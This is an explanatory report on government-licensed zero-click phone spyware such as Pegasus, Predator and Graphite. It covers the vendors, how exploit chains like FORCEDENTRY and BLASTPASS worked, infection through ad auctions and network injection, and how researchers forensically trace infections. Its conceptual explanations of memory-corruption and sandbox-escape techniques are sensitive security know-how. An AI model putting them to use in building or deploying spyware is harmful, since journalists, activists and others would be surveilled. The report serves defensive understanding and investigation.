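# Zero-click phone spyware against high-value individuals and how it is exposed

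## Phone spyware sold to governments: makers, buyers and basic terms

Mercenary spyware is surveillance software that private companies build and sell, or more often license, to governments. Once it is on a phone, the operator can read messages, copy files, track the owner's movements and switch on the microphone and camera. The companies market it for use against terrorists and serious criminals, but their customers have also used it against journalists, lawyers, activists, opposition politicians and foreign officials, and most of what outsiders know about the technology comes from such cases. Some of it is installed through a zero-click attack, which requires no action by the phone's owner, while a one-click attack requires one, usually opening a link.

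Pegasus, the best known of these products, was discovered on an iPhone in August 2016. Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights defender in the United Arab Emirates, received two text messages promising "new secrets" about torture in the country's prisons, each with a link. He had been targeted with two other companies' spyware in 2011 and 2012, so he was wary and sent the messages to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Researchers there opened the link on a spare iPhone and watched unknown software install itself. Citizen Lab's *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016) traced the software to NSO Group, an Israeli company, and named the UAE government as the likely operator.

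### From a flaw to an implant

When a friend sends you a photo, your messaging app turns the file into a thumbnail before you touch the notification. The app reads the picture's width and height from the file and sets aside memory to match. If the programmer forgot to check that the rest of the file fits in that memory, the app has a *vulnerability*, a software mistake that an attacker can use. A file with too much data then spills into neighbouring memory, which usually crashes the app. An *exploit* is an input, in this case a picture, carefully built so that the spill makes the phone run the attacker's instructions.

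Those instructions can do little on their own, because a phone runs each app in a *sandbox*, a set of restrictions on the files, sensors and other programs that the app's code can reach. An intruder who comes in through the thumbnail code faces the same restrictions. The *kernel* is the core of the operating system. It allocates memory, controls the hardware and enforces the sandboxes, so an attacker who takes it over can lift the restrictions. This usually requires an *exploit chain*, a sequence of several exploits that each remove one layer of the phone's protection. The last step installs the *implant*, the spyware program that collects the data. Mansoor's link led to a chain of three exploits, one for the browser and two for the kernel.

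A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers use before the software's maker has issued a fix. An *n-day* is a flaw that the maker has fixed but that attackers can still use on phones whose owners haven't updated. A flaw remains a zero-day until the fix is released, even if the maker already knows about it. The three flaws that Citizen Lab reported to Apple in August 2016 were therefore still zero-days during the days Apple spent preparing a patch. They became n-days when Apple released iOS 9.3.5, useless against anyone who installed the update but as dangerous as before to everyone else. The implant switched off automatic updates on the phones it infected. All three flaws were also exploited *in the wild*, meaning that somebody used them against a real target and not just in a research demonstration.

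### What an implant can do

Citizen Lab and the mobile security company Lookout analyzed the 2016 implant. It could record WhatsApp and Viber calls and collect data from many apps, including Gmail, iMessage, Telegram, Skype, Facebook and WeChat. It also tracked the phone's location and took the calendar, contacts and saved passwords, including those for Wi-Fi networks. Stolen passwords can give access to things that were never on the phone.

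Later descriptions are broader. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) reports that Pegasus lets an attacker do anything the user can do and also covertly turn on the microphone and camera. Rival products have similar capabilities. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) reports that Predator infected the phone of Thanasis Koukakis, a Greek journalist, exposing his contacts, documents and messages and giving its operator the use of his microphone and camera.

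End-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp, Signal and iMessage advertise, doesn't protect against an implant on the phone. The encryption scrambles a message on the sender's phone and unscrambles it on the recipient's, so that nobody in between can read it, including the phone network and the company that runs the app. But the recipient's phone must hold the message in readable form to display it, and an implant can read it there. The 2016 implant recorded WhatsApp calls without breaking the encryption, by inserting its own code into the app, waiting for a call to begin and recording the sound on the phone itself.

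Much of what is known about Pegasus from the inside comes from a leaked PDF of technical specifications, apparently written by NSO in 2013. A reseller that supplied the Mexican government had forwarded it to Hacking Team, a competing Italian company, and it became public when Hacking Team's emails were leaked in 2015. Sales material warrants some scepticism, but Citizen Lab confirmed many of the listed functions in the real implant. According to the document, NSO prioritised keeping Pegasus hidden over keeping it running. The implant took photos and recorded the room only when the phone was idle and its screen was off, and it could delete itself when discovery looked likely.

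### The companies and what they license

NSO Group, founded in 2010, needs approval from Israel's defence ministry to license its Pegasus spyware abroad. The US Commerce Department put Candiru, another Israeli company, on a trade blacklist in 2021. Intellexa, which sells Predator, was founded by Tal Dilian, a former commander in Israeli military intelligence. Atlantic Council's *Markets matter* (2024) describes Intellexa as a "complex web of holding companies and vendors", which makes it hard to tell which companies are part of the firm.

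Paragon, which makes Graphite, has the closest ties to the United States of these companies. It still does its research and development in Israel, but a Florida private equity firm, AE Industrial Partners, owns it and has merged it with REDLattice, an American defence contractor. *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the two earned $267 million in the year to June 2026 and plan to list on the Nasdaq around the end of the year. REDLattice's chief executive, Andy Boyd, was a senior CIA official.

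These four are only the best known. Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (2024) mapped 435 entities in 42 countries, not all of them makers. Brokers and resellers connect makers with buyers. Atlantic Council's follow-up, *Mythical Beasts* (2026), describes these intermediaries as essential to the trade and as a gap in current policy. Other firms deliver the spyware. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (October 2026) described Discover-Tech, an Israeli company that poses as an advertising business and places online ads that infect the phones and computers on which they appear, in this case with Candiru's spyware.

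What a government buys is less like a program on a disc than like a subscription. The 2013 document sets out how the parts fit together:

1. The operator, an employee of the government customer, sends the target a link.
2. When the phone opens the link, it contacts a relay server, which passes the request to an installation server on the customer's own premises.
3. The installation server checks what kind of phone is asking. If it has a chain for that model, it sends the chain back through the relay. If the infection fails, the target's browser lands on some harmless website.
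4. The implant returns what it collects through another series of relays, which hide the government at the far end, to a second server on the customer's premises.

The company supplies the exploits and the software, while the customer picks the target, launches the attack and keeps the data it collects. The details will have changed since 2013, but the companies still describe the same division of labour and rely on it when accused of abuse. Paragon has said that it has no technical means of knowing whether customers misuse Graphite and no way to disable a customer who does, according to a WIRED article cited in *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London* (Sandvik, 2026). It has also said that without essential updates the system becomes ineffective in about 12 hours. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that it can't disable a customer, because withholding updates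 would have nearly the same effect, even if Paragon can't see whom the customer is targeting. When evidence of abuse in Italy appeared in 2025, Paragon cancelled its two contracts with the country's intelligence services without investigating.

The 12-hour figure is Paragon's own, and Sandvik doubts that such cut-offs achieve much. Russia used a phone-extraction tool from another company, Cellebrite, after Cellebrite had ended the contract. The dependence on updates is still plausible, because phone makers keep fixing flaws and a customer that can't find new ones has to get them from someone who can.

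### Company, customer, top-tier agency

Three kinds of actor are easy to confuse. The *company* (NSO, Paragon) builds the tool. The *spyware customer* is the government body that buys and operates it. A *top-tier agency* is a state intelligence service that can find, build and run its own exploit chains, so it doesn't need the company. Few governments can do this, partly because of the cost. In November 2015 Zerodium, a firm that buys exploits, paid a million dollars for a chain similar to the one used on Mansoor.

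The terms describe roles in an operation and don't rank countries. The United States has both top-tier agencies and spyware customers. Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) cites a New York Times report that the Drug Enforcement Administration has used Graphite, and CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware* (2026) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement has bought it. In 2018, the CIA bought Pegasus for the government of Djibouti, but Djibouti was the customer because it was to operate the spyware.

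If a spyware company's staff help carry out a customer's attack, or its servers are used in one, the company is doing more than selling a tool. In December 2024, a US court held NSO itself liable for attacks on some 1,400 WhatsApp users.

Sometimes nobody can say what kind of actor was behind an attack. In June 2023 Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported a zero-click campaign against iPhones that became known as Operation Triangulation. The oldest traces dated from 2019, and the attacks were still going on when Kaspersky reported them. Schneier (2023), in *Operation Triangulation*, quoted the finding and added that nobody had yet attributed the campaign. A campaign that runs for four years without being linked to a known vendor looks like the work of a top-tier agency, but that is an inference from the lack of a link, not from direct evidence.

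### The investigators

Citizen Lab and Amnesty International's Security Lab do most of the public analysis of victims' phones. The Security Lab publishes the Mobile Verification Toolkit, a free program that searches a phone's data for traces of known spyware. Both groups need someone to give them a phone, or at least a copy of its records.

Apple, Google and WhatsApp (owned by Meta) run the systems through which attacks travel, so they can notice patterns across many users and fix the flaws that attackers exploit. They also send *threat notifications*, which warn users that somebody has targeted them but don't prove that the attack succeeded. Google's researchers also analyze captured exploits, and commercial firms such as Lookout, Kaspersky and iVerify publish their own findings.

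A notification usually leads to an investigation by researchers. In Serbia in 2026, members of the student protest movement received notifications from Apple and turned to the SHARE Foundation, a local digital rights group, which brought in Citizen Lab and Amnesty. At least 14 people turned out to be targets. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reported another target, the rector of the University of Belgrade, Vladan Đokić, whose phone had been infected with Pegasus that year.

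The main dates so far:

- **August 2016:** Citizen Lab and Lookout publish the first technical analyses of Pegasus.
- **2019:** WhatsApp discloses Pegasus attacks on its users.
- **July 2021:** A group of news organisations and Amnesty publish the Pegasus Project, which draws on a leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers.
- **June 2023:** Kaspersky reports Operation Triangulation.
- **January 2025:** WhatsApp says that Paragon's spyware targeted about 90 of its users.
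- **26 February 2026:** A Greek court convicts four executives with links to Intellexa, Dilian among them.
- **2 September 2026:** Citizen Lab confirms Pegasus on the iPhone of a Serbian student activist.
- **15 October 2026:** Citizen Lab and the security firm Confiant report that online ads infected devices at Al Jazeera, those of at least 45 journalists by the count in Smalley (2026), in *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say*.
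- **19 October 2026:** Citizen Lab reports the infection of Đokić's phone.

### Why AI labs come into it

The people on that list are mostly journalists, activists and politicians. Employees of AI companies could also be targets, because a state may want their employers' model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies the weights has the model. Hackers have already targeted some of these employees by email. In 2024 a group with apparent ties to China sent malware to OpenAI staff, without success, as Fortune (2024) reported, and Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) describes a narrow campaign against AI experts at one American company. Both relied on an attachment that somebody had to open. There is much less evidence of zero-click attacks. iVerify (2025) found rare crashes, of a sort it associates with such attacks, on iPhones whose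 owners included people at AI companies. Apple fixed the flaw but disputes iVerify's account, according to Axios (2025). It is therefore an open question whether states attack lab staff through their phones and, if they can, whether fear of losing an expensive exploit chain would make them delay using it to steal weights.

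## What a zero-click attack is and how its exploit chain works

A zero-click attack compromises a phone without its owner tapping, opening or approving anything, so the usual advice about suspicious links doesn't help. Beer and Groß (2021) wrote in *A deep dive into an NSO zero-click iMessage exploit* that nobody could prevent such an attack, short of not using a device. In 2022, Apple introduced Lockdown Mode, which makes some of these attacks harder. Beer and Groß worked at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days in widely used software, including other companies'. Their analysis of a captured NSO exploit is one of the most detailed public accounts of a zero-click attack.

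### Why phones process files before anyone looks

A phone processes a message before its owner sees it. It checks whether the message contains text, a photo or a video, makes thumbnails, and may fetch the title and image of a linked page. Each of these jobs needs a *parser*, software that reads a file and works out its structure. The parser has to handle whatever arrives, and in most messaging apps anyone who knows the owner's phone number can send something.

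Calls work similarly. Before your phone rings, it has already exchanged data with the caller's phone to set up the connection. Web pages are worse in one respect, because much of their content doesn't come from the site you chose to visit. A news page may include images, fonts and small programs from dozens of other companies, and the browser loads and runs them all automatically.

Phone makers mostly let phones parse incoming content without asking the user. Asking would mean losing previews, and users would have no good way to decide, since a malicious photo looks like any other from the outside. Makers instead try to limit the damage by fixing flaws in the parsers and running them in sandboxes. A zero-click attack therefore has to start from a flaw in a parser that strangers can reach.

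### FORCEDENTRY, stage by stage

Citizen Lab (2021) discovered the exploit it named FORCEDENTRY on a Saudi activist's phone that was infected with Pegasus. The exploit worked against the latest iPhones of the time, and against Macs and Apple Watches. Citizen Lab believed it had been in use since at least February 2021.

NSO's attack arrived through iMessage as PDF files with names ending in ".gif", the usual ending for short animations. To make these animations loop forever, iMessage prepared an altered copy of each one before the message appeared. Apple's programmers apparently meant to copy the file and change one setting, but the function they used decoded the whole picture and drew it again. It also ignored the file's name and, according to Willison's (2021) summary of the finding, passed the contents to a range of image libraries to identify their format. A file called ".gif" could therefore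 reach more than 20 decoders, some for formats that hardly anyone sends by phone.

PDFs can contain pictures in JBIG2, a format from around 2000 for scanned black-and-white pages. JBIG2 saves space by storing each shape once. If a page has 400 letter e's that look alike, the file contains one e and 400 positions. This can replace a shape with one that is only nearly alike, and some Xerox scanners became notorious for turning 6s into 8s. The format therefore also lets a file correct a shape by combining it with a second pattern, pixel by pixel. Most of the attack depended on this correction feature.

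NSO first needed a flaw in the decoder. The decoder added up the number of shapes in the file to calculate how much memory to reserve. Its counter had a maximum, and a total above that maximum made it start again from zero. The decoder then reserved far too little memory and wrote past the end of it. NSO arranged the file so that this overflow changed the decoder's record of its canvas size, which let the decoder "draw" on memory far outside the picture.

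Even with that ability, NSO could not know in advance which spot in memory to overwrite, because iPhones load programs at random positions. An attack through a web browser can get around this by using JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, to inspect memory and calculate the right addresses. JBIG2 has no programming language, so NSO built a substitute from the correction feature.

A black-and-white pixel is either 0 or 1. JBIG2 can combine two pixels with logical operations such as AND, which gives 1 if both are 1, and XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of them is. Those operations are enough for arithmetic. When adding 1 and 1, XOR gives the last digit (0) and AND gives the digit to carry (1), making 10, which is two in binary. Repeating this for 64 digits, passing the carries along, can add numbers as large as the ones an iPhone's processor works with.

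Beer and Groß found more than 70,000 such commands in the file. Together, the commands formed a small computer, with storage for numbers, an adder and a circuit that compared two values. The phone ran it while decompressing one picture. The computer searched the memory, calculated the addresses it needed and started the next stage. Security researchers call this a *weird machine*, a computer assembled from features that were never meant for computing.

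The code was now running on the phone, but in a sandboxed process, which has limited rights. In a second article, Beer and Groß (2022) described how it escaped. Sandbox escapes often rely on another memory error, but this one used only *logic bugs*. In a logic bug, software does what its programmers wrote but allows something they would have refused.

The escape relied on NSPredicate, an Apple feature for writing search filters, such as "all contacts whose surname starts with A". Programs on the phone can send these filters to each other. A filter can also call other operating system functions, which makes it almost a program. The exploit passed a doctored filter to a process with more rights, which evaluated it.

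iPhones run only code that Apple has approved, a rule known as *code signing*. The filter didn't break the rule, because to the phone it was data, and all the code that acted on it was Apple's. *Apple's Predicament* (2023), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, described the technique as a way around code signing, the random memory layout and every other protection then in place.

Apple fixed the counting error on 13 September 2021. That fix alone would have left strangers able to reach the other decoders, so Apple also restricted access to them. From iOS 15, released a week later, the phone handled these animations entirely inside BlastDoor, a stricter sandbox for incoming messages. For phones that stayed on iOS 14, an October update reduced the image formats that the old code would accept.

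The search filters were harder to deal with because many legitimate programs use them. Apple restricted what a filter could do, but *Apple's Predicament* showed that an attacker could completely circumvent the restrictions in iOS 16. Attackers had also kept using the idea, and Beer (2023) found a payload of the same family in the sandbox escape of an iPhone chain that Google and Amnesty International discovered in April 2023.

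### BLASTPASS, Graphite and the WhatsApp–Apple chain

The next well-documented NSO exploit to use an image was BLASTPASS, which Citizen Lab found in September 2023 on the phone of an employee of a civil society organisation in Washington. This time the attachment was a pass for Apple's Wallet app, the kind of file airlines use for boarding passes, and it contained an image in Google's WebP format. WebP compresses images using lookup tables. The decoder reserved enough memory for the largest table its programmers thought possible, but a malformed image could require a larger one.

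Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) notes that the exploit closely resembled FORCEDENTRY, since both used an iMessage attachment and an obscure compression format. The BLASTPASS flaw allowed a single small write past the end of a table, after which the decoder stopped processing the image. The rest of the exploit had to turn that one misplaced value into control of the process. The author had first suspected another computer built from image operations and wrote his own WebP parser to look for it, but he was wrong.

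Apple released iOS 16.6.1 on 7 September 2023 to fix the image flaw and another in how Wallet checked incoming passes. The faulty WebP code came from a shared library that Chrome also used, so Google had to patch the browser a few days later. A flaw in one widely used decoder can put phones, computers and browsers at risk at the same time.

Paragon's Graphite spyware infected Android phones and iPhones in different ways. The Android attack came through WhatsApp. By published accounts, the attacker added the target to a WhatsApp group and sent a PDF, which the phone processed automatically. Citizen Lab (2025) examined several phones from Italy and found clear signs that the spyware had been loaded into WhatsApp and other apps. WhatsApp stopped the attack on its servers, so users didn't have to install an update.

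The iPhone attack came through iMessage. Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* covers two journalists whom Apple notified on 29 April 2025. One was Ciro Pellegrino of the Italian news site Fanpage.it. The other, a prominent European journalist, had Graphite on a phone running iOS 18.2.1 in January and early February 2025, according to findings quoted in *Apple's iMessage flaw exploited by Paragon spyware to target journalists*. Apple's security notes describe the flaw as a logic error in the handling of a photo or video shared through an iCloud link. Apple fixed it in iOS 18.3.1 in February 2025 but listed it publicly only in June. Nobody has published an analysis of this exploit comparable to those of FORCEDENTRY and BLASTPASS, so the steps after entry are much less clear.

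The fourth chain, from the summer of 2025, combined flaws in WhatsApp's and Apple's software. WhatsApp users can link a laptop to their phone, and the linked devices send each other messages to stay synchronised. WhatsApp's apps for iPhone and Mac didn't fully check who had sent these messages, so a stranger could send one that made the target's device fetch content from an address the stranger had chosen. Separately, a malicious picture could make Apple's image software write outside its allotted memory. An attacker could use the first flaw to deliver a picture that exploited the second, without the target doing anything.

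WhatsApp added the missing check to its apps, and Apple tightened the limits on memory in iOS 18.6.2, released on 20 August 2025. WhatsApp said that attackers "may have" combined the two flaws against specific users. It notified fewer than 200 people and didn't name the attacker.

An attacker who finds a new flaw in the same place can often keep the rest of the chain, so fixing a flaw does not necessarily close the route. The WebP fix stopped BLASTPASS, but iMessage still had to parse attachments from strangers. When Apple moved animations into BlastDoor, it made a group of flaws harder to use, including undiscovered ones. Neither step ended attacks through iMessage. The Pegasus infection of the Serbian student activist that Citizen Lab confirmed in September 2026 was also a zero-click attack through iMessage.

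### Infection through an ad

In all these attacks, the attacker needs the target's phone number or account. Online advertising offers a way to reach a phone without either.

When you open an app or web page with ad space, companies usually bid for that space in an automated auction that takes a fraction of a second. The auctioneer sends each potential buyer a *bid request*, which describes the person about to see the ad. The request can include identifiers for the device, its internet (IP) address and sometimes its precise location (Rijo, 2026, *Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack*). A buyer can use this information to bid only when a particular person will see the ad.

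The request doesn't normally contain a name. CPJ, the Committee to Protect Journalists, describes profiles tied to a *mobile advertising ID*, a code that tech and ad companies assign to a phone. Identifying the phone's owner takes more work, but location helps because few people spend their nights at one particular address and their days in one particular newsroom. A more direct method is to match advertising IDs to phone numbers. Smalley reports that another user of Discover-Tech's software, whom Citizen Lab calls Dark Cartographer, did this by exploiting weaknesses at mobile carriers. A company can collect the data without buying an ad, because every bidder receives the request, including those that lose.

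The second half of the problem is that an ad is rarely just a picture. It can contain JavaScript, which runs as soon as the ad appears. Discover-Tech, the Israeli company that posed as an advertising business, combined the two. Its platform, Controlium, let spyware companies profile people in bulk, work out who they were and pick some of them for infection. From the account in Rijo, an infection goes roughly like this:

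1. The target opens an app or page that sells its ad space by auction.
2. Discover-Tech recognises the device in the bid request and buys the space.
3. The ad appears and its code contacts a Discover-Tech server.
4. The device is passed on to a Candiru *validator*, a server that decides whether to go ahead with this visitor.
5. If the infection succeeds, the implant reports to a *command server*, from which the operator controls it.

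According to Smalley, Discover-Tech avoided giving malicious code to the companies that ran the auctions and displayed the ads, so a company that inspected the ad beforehand would have had little to find. Google and IAB Europe, an industry association, had listed Discover-Tech as an approved vendor since 2020. In four months, Discover-Tech bid on 3.77 billion chances to show an ad, across almost 200,000 apps and sites. Google and IAB Europe removed it from their lists in early October 2026, shortly before Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection* (2026) came out.

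Al Jazeera gave Citizen Lab the logs of its internal network, which repeatedly showed devices contacting a Discover-Tech domain, then Candiru's validator, then one of its command servers. Citizen Lab also recovered a malicious file from a compromised device that contained the addresses of Candiru's command servers. It attributes the attack to Candiru with high confidence. Citizen Lab had earlier found that government operatives used Pegasus to hack 36 personal phones of Al Jazeera staff in July and August 2020, in that case through iMessage.

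The number of devices the ads infected is less certain. Citizen Lab's summary states that devices at Al Jazeera were targeted and infected, but accounts differ on what the figure of 45 counts. CBC News, quoted in Heer's *How Targeted Ads Become a Pipeline for Zero-Click Mercenary Spyware* (2026), reported at least 45 infected devices in 2024 and 2025. Smalley wrote that devices used by at least 45 journalists were infected. CPJ's *Israeli ad-tech firm enables spyware targeting* (2026) reports that at least 45 devices were targeted, and EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (2026) adds that this isn't a count of confirmed infections.

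How many of the 45 devices were infected depends on how far along the sequence each one got. A device that contacts a command server is very probably infected, because ordinary software would not normally connect to one. Contact with an earlier server is much weaker evidence. The ads sent millions of devices to Candiru's servers, probably for tracking, but nobody thinks it infected millions of people. Without a breakdown of the 45 by step, the safe conclusion is that the operation targeted at least 45 devices and infected some of them.

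They weren't necessarily phones either. The file Citizen Lab recovered is a Windows program, so it came from a computer. It is good evidence that ads can deliver mercenary spyware, but it doesn't show this happening on an iPhone, which would require a different exploit.

Other companies had the idea of delivering spyware through ads earlier. In 2023 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that Insanet had developed a way to do this through ad networks, according to Scientific American. Intellexa, the maker of Predator, had a system called Aladdin. CyberInsider's *Intellexa Predator spyware infects phones via ads and 2G exploits* cites internal company documents that describe it as a "remote zero-click" method. The operator supplies the target's IP address or advertising identifier, the ad system shows that device a malicious ad, and viewing the ad is enough to infect it.

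Internal documents show what a company was building or offering, some of which may not have worked. Amnesty International and the security company Recorded Future also found servers and corporate links that fit Aladdin. There is a personal connection to the later case too, as Citizen Lab reports that Discover-Tech's shareholders included a company linked to Sara Hamou, who managed Intellexa's network of companies. Still, the Al Jazeera case is the first in which researchers have demonstrated such an infection of a real target.

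### Network injection

An attacker who controls part of the network can deliver an exploit without a message or an ad. Most websites use HTTPS, which encrypts each page and lets the browser check that it came from the right place, but some still send pages unencrypted. When a phone requests an unencrypted page, equipment at the mobile operator or a fake phone mast near the target can reply in the site's place and redirect the browser to a server with an exploit. This is called *network injection*.

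Ahmed Eltantawy, a former member of Egypt's parliament, faced both this method and the older one in 2023, after announcing that he would run for president. Citizen Lab found that someone had sent him links to Predator by text message and WhatsApp. In August and September, equipment along his Vodafone Egypt connection also redirected his phone when he visited certain unencrypted sites. Unlike the links, the redirection could work without his believing a message, as long as he kept using the web.

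Network injection suits a government targeting someone in its own country, where it can order a mobile operator to cooperate. Abroad, it would have to break into an operator or send someone with equipment near the target. Ads don't have this limit, because a buyer in one country can bid to show an ad on a phone in almost any other.

### Which attacks count as zero-click

Companies and journalists call both the attack on Eltantawy and attacks through malicious ads zero-click, even though Eltantawy opened a web page and so does anyone who sees such an ad. A definition that rules out "opening anything" would, if read literally, exclude both. *Lessons Learned From 'AdFection' and What To Do Next* (Budington and Klosowski, 2026) explains that the term applies to the ads because their code runs automatically once they are delivered, without the user interacting with them.

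The definition works if it counts only actions that the attacker has to persuade the target to take. Eltantawy would have visited those sites anyway, so he needed no persuading and had no request to accept or refuse. This rule sorts the common cases as follows.

| How the attack arrives | What the target does | Type |
|---|---|---|
| An image sent through iMessage | Nothing | Zero-click |
| A call that exploits the phone while it rings | Nothing; the call can go unanswered | Zero-click |
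| An ad that exploits the device when it appears | Opens a page or app for their own reasons | Zero-click |
| A redirection by the mobile network | Opens a page for their own reasons | Zero-click |
| An exploit planted on a site that the target already reads | Opens the site as usual | Zero-click |
| A link in a text message | Opens the link | One-click |
| An exploit on the page behind an ad | Taps the ad | One-click |

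In 2019 NSO's customers attacked WhatsApp users by calling them. The exploit was in the data that the two phones exchange to set up a call, so it worked whether or not anyone picked up. The target might well notice the call, so a zero-click attack isn't necessarily invisible. An exploit that worked only if the target answered would be one-click, even though answering the phone feels more innocent than opening a link.

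Attacks through websites cause the most confusion over the term "zero-click". Adex's *The Coruna iOS Exploit Kit* describes a set of iPhone exploits that attacked when somebody opened a page in Safari, and calls the delivery zero-click. That label fits if the attackers had broken into a site the person already visited regularly, but if they had sent a link to their own site, the attack was one-click, however quickly it started once the page loaded. Nobody calls the 2016 attack on Mansoor zero-click, although the links he was sent would have infected his phone just as automatically.

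Small technical differences can determine whether a malicious ad is a one-click or zero-click attack. In November 2026, Confiant reported on a campaign it calls MoldyRoost, in which opening an ad's landing page was enough to compromise an iPhone running a vulnerable version of iOS. People normally reach a landing page by tapping the ad, which makes this a one-click attack. If the ad redirects the browser automatically, no tap is needed and the attack is zero-click. Insanet's product reportedly worked both with and without a tap, since Pixel Envy's *Government Spyware Is Another Reason to Use an Ad Blocker* notes that iPhones required at least one.

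The term "zero-click" is more useful if it includes attacks through ads or the network, with a note when an attack requires the phone to be in use. A stricter definition would cover only attacks that work on a phone nobody is touching. That would put a malicious ad on a newspaper's front page in the same class as a link from a stranger, although a careful person can refuse the link and has no way of recognising the ad. The stricter definition has some merit, because an attacker who relies on ads or the network has to wait until the target goes online in the right way. The target can also reduce the risk with an ad blocker or by avoiding unencrypted sites, neither of which stops a malicious iMessage.

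"Zero-click" describes how an exploit chain enters the phone, and the later stages can be the same whether or not the target has to click. A spyware company with a good kernel exploit can use it after an initial exploit delivered through an image, an ad or a link, depending on which it has for the target's phone. A customer may therefore use a zero-click attack on one person and send a link to another.

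### Zero-click and zero-day

The terms "zero-click" and "zero-day" often appear together but mean different things. An attack is zero-click if it requires no action from the target, and zero-day if it exploits a flaw for which the software's maker has not issued a fix. An attack can be either, both or neither.

FORCEDENTRY was both a zero-click and a zero-day attack until 13 September 2021. After that date, the same file sent to a phone that hadn't been updated was still a zero-click attack, but it used an n-day. Beer describes the iPhone chain from April 2023 as a zero-day chain that attackers delivered through a malicious link, so it was one-click. Google gave Apple seven days before it would publish, and Apple issued its fix on 7 April. When Google described Coruna in March 2026, it worked on nothing newer than iOS 17.2.1, a version more than two years old. Sent as a link, Coruna would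 have been a one-click attack with n-days, which is the least sophisticated combination but still enough to take over an old phone.

Installing updates promptly stops an n-day even if the attack is zero-click, and refusing to open links stops a one-click attack even if it uses a zero-day. Neither habit helps against a zero-click attack that uses a zero-day.

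## What counts as evidence that a phone was attacked

The owner of an infected phone usually notices nothing, so evidence of an attack has to come from records, such as the phone's logs, data on the servers it contacted or activity Apple detected. Many records show only that somebody tried to infect the phone. The table is ordered roughly from evidence of an attempt to evidence of an infection.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
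|---|---|---|
| Threat notification | Apple, Google or WhatsApp is confident that somebody targeted this user | Whether the attack worked, and usually whose spyware it was |
| Crash log | A program failed while handling something | Whether an exploit or an ordinary software mistake caused the failure |
| Forensic indicator, a trace that researchers have tied to known spyware | The spyware ran, if the trace is the name of its process; mere contact, if it is an attacker's account name | Who operated the spyware |
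| Contact with a known spyware server | The attack reached the phone, and very probably worked if this was a command server | Who operated the spyware, since relays hide the customer |
| Captured exploit or implant | How the attack works, and often who made it | Whether an exploit found on its own worked on this phone |

A crash alone is weak evidence of an attack. Exploits corrupt memory, so a failed attempt often crashes the targeted program, but ordinary software bugs also cause crashes. That is why Apple and iVerify could disagree about crashes on iPhones whose owners included people at AI companies.

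A crash can be much stronger evidence of an attack when the phone has other traces from the same minutes. On the evening of 23 June 2021, the iPhone of the activist Carine Kanimba received dozens of iMessage notifications within two minutes. Several iMessage processes then crashed and restarted, and five minutes later it happened again. Within seconds of the second crash, a part of the phone that handles calls contacted the internet, and soon afterwards Pegasus processes were running. Amnesty International's *Forensic Methodology Report* (2021) treats this sequence as one successful attack. The same phone had received a similar series of attachments on 17 May, but Amnesty found no evidence that the earlier attempt had worked. Those attachments had ".gif" in their names, like the FORCEDENTRY files.

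Even a captured exploit may prove only that someone tried to infect the phone. A FORCEDENTRY file sent to a phone that already had Apple's fix could have stayed among the attachments without doing anything.

### How Amnesty traced an infection

Amnesty's Security Lab developed much of its method on the phones of two Moroccans, the activist Maati Monjib and the journalist Omar Radi. Monjib had received text messages with links to domains that researchers knew from earlier Pegasus attacks. His browsing history also showed that he tried to open Yahoo on 22 July 2019, and that three milliseconds later Safari recorded a redirection to a page with a long, random-looking address. The attackers had used network injection, as Eltantawy's attackers did four years later.

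Safari keeps its history for only a few months, so the lab looked for traces of the same server elsewhere. The browser also saves the small icon of each site it visits in a separate database, which Pegasus had left intact. On Radi's phone, that database still had entries for the attack server from February 2019.

iOS also records how much data each process, or running program, sends and receives. On both phones this record included a process called "bh", which had run right after visits to the suspicious server. The traces on Radi's phone from 11 February 2019 fit together like this:

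- **14:45:45:** The browser creates a storage file for the attack server.
- **14:45:53:** Safari records the server's icon.
- **14:45:54:** A new settings file appears, probably to stop the phone from sending crash reports to Apple.
- **14:45:56:** The process "bh" runs.
- **14:46:23:** Another unknown process, "roleaboutd", is running.

No single entry would have proved an attack, since an unfamiliar process might be an obscure part of iOS. A process that starts seconds after contact with an attack server, on two people's phones, is much harder to explain innocently. Amnesty also checked that recent versions of iOS contained no legitimate programs with the same names as the suspicious processes it found after "bh".

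### From one captured sample to other victims

The 2016 attack on Mansoor provided a link to NSO that didn't depend on the servers. The code Citizen Lab captured in that attack referred to "bh", and a file in the same package used the name "BridgeHead". Lookout had said this component unpacked the next stage of the spyware and put it in place. A name in a Moroccan phone's log therefore matched code from an attack in the Emirates about three years earlier.

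Amnesty then found "bh" on the phone of Joseph Breham, a French human rights lawyer. This time it had started 26 seconds after the first recorded network activity of Apple's Photos app, so the attackers had probably used a different route to install the same spyware. Other unknown processes followed it, and Amnesty could search for their names on the next phone. Many of the names imitated those of Apple's processes, such as Pegasus's "launchafd", which resembles the real iOS process "launchd".

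The lab also connected cases through the attackers' iCloud accounts. One account appeared in the records of seven phones, including those of Radi, Breham and the French journalist Lénaïg Bredoux. This suggests that a single spyware customer was interested in all seven people, but Amnesty warns that finding such an account doesn't by itself prove an attack.

Building a list this way is risky because each new indicator depends on earlier ones, so an early mistake could spread. To have its work checked, Amnesty gave Citizen Lab backups of several phones without any background on them, and Citizen Lab confirmed Pegasus infections in four. Citizen Lab's *Independent Peer Review of Amnesty International’s Forensic Methods for Identifying Pegasus Spyware* (2021) also compared Amnesty's 45 process names with a list from the lab's own cases. The lists shared 28 names, and Citizen Lab had never seen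 any of the 45 in a legitimate app. The two labs weren't completely independent, since they had exchanged lists of server names in July 2020, but they had compiled their process names separately.

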